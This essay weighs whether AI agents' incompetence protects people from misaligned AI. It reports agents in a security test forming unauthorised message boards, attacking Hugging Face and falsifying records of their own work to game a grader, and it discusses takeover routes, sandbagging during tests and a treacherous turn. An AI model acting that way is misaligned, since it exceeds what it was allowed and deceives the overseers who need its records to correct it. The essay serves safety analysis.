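Luna has lost tens of thousands of dollars running a gift shop, even with people helping it every day. A similar agent with hostile aims would presumably also struggle to run anything large. AI researchers call a system misaligned when its aims conflict with those of the people it should serve. As long as misaligned systems are too incompetent to do great harm, people have a safety margin in which to find and correct them. How long that margin lasts depends partly on whether the weaknesses that made the shops fail would also hold back a system pursuing its own plans.

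The argument that incompetence protects people runs as follows:

1. Taking over from humans, or doing harm on a similar scale, would require sustained organization. An AI system would have to obtain money and equipment, divide up work and keep a plan going for months.
2. Current agents cannot sustain that kind of organization.
3. They will remain unable to, or people will see them improving in good time.
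4. Therefore, misaligned systems that try to do great harm will fail early, while the damage is still small, and their failures will warn people.

The shops and simulations support the second premise, at least for businesses. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI Governance Tracker's unsigned summary of the international review with the same title, makes a similar judgement about AI in general. It says that current systems lack the capabilities for a full loss of human control but are improving in the relevant areas. The review came out in February 2026, before the summer's most striking evidence about how agents organize themselves.

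### Would a takeover need an organization?

Several authors assume that AI agents would be more dangerous if they could run organizations competently, including Backlund and Petersson, whose vending simulation tests whether agents can acquire capital. The International AI Safety Report says humans could lose control if systems learn to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses historical analogies to argue that a "significantly smarter and better organized agent" usually reshapes its surroundings to suit itself.

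None of this shows that organization is necessary. Past conquerors had to feed and pay their armies, which would explain why the winners were well organized. An AI system might instead use an organization that people already run. An agent working inside an AI company would not have to sell anything or hire anyone, because the company already pays for and repairs the computers it runs on. If the agent could stay there unnoticed and influence how the company built its next models, it could gain power without running an organization itself. That would take planning and discipline, but Luna's trouble with candles and staff rotas is little evidence of whether an agent could do it.

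The first premise is therefore most plausible for an AI system that leaves its developer's computers and has to support itself. It would need to earn or steal enough money to rent other computers, and like a business, it would have suppliers, bills and deadlines.

### Twenty steps, or twenty attempts

How much protection incompetence gives also depends on the kind of plan. Suppose a plan has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will complete the plan 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will complete the plan 82% of the time. With 100 steps, the figures are 0.6% and 37%.

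This is a problem for the claim that people will see agents improving. A tester who gave agents only whole 100-step projects would see the first agent almost never succeed and the second succeed more than a third of the time, although their success rates on each step differ by only four percentage points. The safety margin could shrink gradually but seem to vanish from one model to the next. Testers would notice the change sooner if they also measured how often single steps fail.

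The calculation underestimates agents that can notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent gets a second, independent try at each step, a step fails only when both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time at 95% reliability. The 20-step plan then succeeds 95% of the time instead of 36%. But if half of the second tries fail for the same reason as the first, the plan succeeds only 60% of the time.

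Other plans need only one success in many attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the agent makes 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. An agent that is 86% reliable at each step has about a 5% chance of completing a 20-step plan. It would be a very bad manager, but it could still be dangerous if it could keep trying without penalty.

Failed attempts usually have consequences for the agent. If people notice half of the failures and shut the agent down for good the first time they notice one, its chance of succeeding within 20 attempts falls from 64% to about 10%. If they notice only one failure in ten, the chance is 33%. The attempts may also all fail for the same reason, and then repeating them adds little. So an incompetent agent is much less dangerous when people are watching for its failures and can stop it.

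### Cheap additions after release

People can also make an agent more competent by adding to its model after the developer has released it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much more computing power the developer would have needed to get the same improvement from a bigger training run. An addition has a compute-equivalent gain of 5 if it makes a model perform as well as one trained with five times the computing power.

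One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much computation in training. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computation as its original training.

Most of the additions in the survey had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the computing for training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, and the cheapest fine-tuning, at less than 0.01%, would cost under $5,000. Far more people can afford that than can afford to train a leading model, and the model's developer may never learn what those people have built.

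These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of the gains applied to only one kind of task. They lacked the data to calculate a gain for two of their three examples of scaffolding. The third, a programming agent, had a gain above 10 but cost about 80 times as much to run. Developers now train many of these abilities into their models from the start, so others should have less to add.

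More recent evidence about business is mixed. In the simulated online stores, the gain from the agent program Hermes depended heavily on the model. This offers little protection, because people with bad intentions can try several models and keep the one that gains most. New models will give them more to choose from, and newer models also earned more in most of the simulations.

### What do the tests miss?

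A test with poor scaffolding will understate what a model can do. Backlund and Petersson gave their vending agents a basic loop with a few tools, because a more elaborate program could have favoured some models over others. That is sensible for comparing models, but it means a low score shows only that the model did badly with that program. GPT-6 Astra's puzzle-game scores showed how much a different program can add.

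Tests can also overstate agents' competence because they leave out problems like Mona's missing stove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that evaluations before release often fail to predict how systems behave in the real world. According to AI Governance Tracker, the report also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A misaligned model that could tell the difference might deliberately hide its ability during tests, and people would then not see the safety margin shrinking.

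Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that testing business skills is risky. A benchmark gives developers something to optimise for, so a test meant to warn people about agents that can acquire capital may help produce them. They ran theirs anyway because, without measurements, people might be unprepared when agents gained this ability. Their reasoning seems sound, since companies that sell business agents would measure the agents' profits with or without a safety benchmark.

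### Reasons the margin might last

Copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so an organization made up of them can't rely on its members to correct one another. This would be a serious handicap for a group of agents in conflict with people. But developers also use AI to monitor AI, and a monitor running on the same model as the agents it watches may miss the same things they do. Shared blind spots therefore protect people only if the overseers don't have them too.

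Hostile settings are another obstacle. The AI shopkeepers gave away their stock to journalists who used a few forged documents. An agent trying to seize power would face banks, police and security teams, who are better at deception than a newsroom and have more reason to try it. This is probably the best reason to think the safety margin is real today, but it only applies once somebody realises that the agent is an opponent.

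Agents also still need human support, as Luna does from Andon Labs. People would refuse to help a misaligned agent if they knew its aims, but they help Luna because they think it is working for them. A misaligned agent that behaved well might get the same help for years.

People may also check agents less carefully as they get used to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. The report also cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours on their own after several months of working with AI. Managers who hand over their purchasing could similarly lose the ability to spot a bad order. An agent could then depend less on human judgement without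 becoming more competent.

### Is a shop the right test?

Many of Claudius's losses came from wanting to please customers. An agent pursuing its own aim would have no obvious reason to hand out discount codes, because they would leave less money for its plan. Some agents have already been much more ruthless when they had a target to meet. Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, and the Astra coffee roasters made sham trades. If shops lose money mainly because their agents are too nice, those losses are weak evidence of how competent a ruthless agent would be.

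But a tendency to please people explains only some of the failures. In the first vending simulation, customers couldn't ask for discounts, yet agents still misread delivery dates and abandoned their businesses. Mona bought 6,000 napkins that no customer had asked for. A misaligned agent would need to remember what it has ordered and understand its surroundings as much as an obedient one would.

Many of Luna and Mona's mistakes, however, involved physical things they could not see, while an agent operating entirely on computers could inspect most of what it was working with. It would also spend more of its time programming, which models do much better than stocking a kitchen. Running a shop is therefore a fair test of whether an agent can keep track of money and promises, but not of how it would handle a plan that consists mostly of computer work.

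### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence about such work comes from an accident at OpenAI. In early July 2026, the company launched tens of thousands of agents to test their skill at computer security. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages on an unauthorised board. In less than a week they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

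In August, METR published an account of this, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. These agents still aimed to get the automated grader to pass them, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the grader worked.

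The agents organized themselves to a surprising degree without a human designing the structure. When the agent that started the board was running out of its computing budget, it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

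The agents also developed rules that let an agent announce a "hold" on shared work or veto a proposal. One agent suggested emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, but dropped the idea after another objected that this would be manipulative. The first personal mailbox failed because nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent came up with the idea again, and others copied it. After an agent accidentally posed as a colleague, at least 19 agents began signing their messages to prove who had written them.

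Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with much more time. This was possible because some agents risked failing at their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. One agent tried to postpone a risky experiment it had promised to run, but another pressed it to keep its promise, and the experiment apparently went ahead. Claudius lost money by giving in to customers in much the same way, but here giving in helped the group because the pressure came from an agent with the same goal.

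The group was less impressive in other respects. Agents duplicated work and sometimes ignored holds. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes proposal and went ahead when nobody replied.

The agents' biggest mistake was believing that the grader would read a record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they were afraid to submit those answers. OpenAI used no such grader, so they could have had perfect scores by submitting. Instead they spent days on a problem that did not exist, and attacked another company in the process. The belief was hard to test because agents stopped running once they had submitted, but a business that spent its whole budget on a nonexistent regulation would soon fail.

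The group's activity fell sharply after many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July. The investigators think something outside the group shut these agents down. The attack had also produced little that helped with the grader, so it might have faded anyway. We therefore don't know whether the group could have replaced its coordinators and carried on.

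The incident weakens the claim that current agents can't organize, but it lasted only days, and OpenAI supplied all the computing power. The agents never had to earn money, keep a customer or pay a bill. They were trying to pass a test and help one another, not to take over anything, although many recognised that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some of the cooperation may have come from that training.

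The account may overstate how well the group worked together. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They spot-checked what they could, but they warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the group was.

### Would early failures warn anyone?

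The safety-margin argument assumes that misaligned systems will act against people before they are able to succeed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described why they might not. In a "treacherous turn", as the LessWrong entry *Treacherous Turn* explains, an AI system behaves well while people could still shut it down or change its goals, and no longer has to pretend once it can resist them. A system that followed this strategy and understood its own incompetence would wait, so people would see no failed attempts.

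The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. His scenario is sometimes called a "sordid stumble", since a system that tried to fake good values would slip up in public first. Andon Labs' agents, which clumsily made things up about reports and tools, fit his view better than Bostrom's. But people catch the clumsy liars, so these examples can't show how many agents lie more skillfully.

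The agents at OpenAI also made mistakes. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to avoid detection by humans. But the agents worked hard at falsifying the records of their own actions to fool the grader, and in about 7% of the transcripts they successfully tested this on a small scale. People investigating an incident rely on the same records, so a group with similar skills that wanted to deceive people could have left much less evidence.

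The investigators searched the transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting humans, but none in which one tried. Some agents had ethical doubts, and one decided to stay out of the attack but did not report it. A criminal scheme with 700 human members would probably have had an informer. If agents rarely inform on one another, people lose a long-standing protection against large conspiracies.

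A warning also has to lead to a response. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says it is unclear whether major alarming events will come, but argues that people are not ready to make full use of them. When a model misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. The supplement's example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after it had caused a scandal.

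The weeks before the Hugging Face attack partly bear this out. OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training as early as May. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in one of its internal systems. The company investigated, paused some of its tests and replaced the system, which wiped the messages agents had left there. It resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next evening agents had set up new boards. The first failure was visible and OpenAI responded quickly, but a larger failure still followed within the week. OpenAI later gave outside investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

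Davidson and colleagues propose that developers keep a "safety buffer", which does not depend on a warning. Developers would introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous, to allow for improvements others may add later. For example, if they thought agents would become dangerous once they could complete half of a set of long projects, they might act when agents completed a fifth. It is hard to know whether that would be early enough. If each project had 100 independent steps, raising an agent's reliability at each step from 98.4% to 99.3% would take it from completing a fifth of the projects to completing half. A single new model or a better set of tools could provide that increase.
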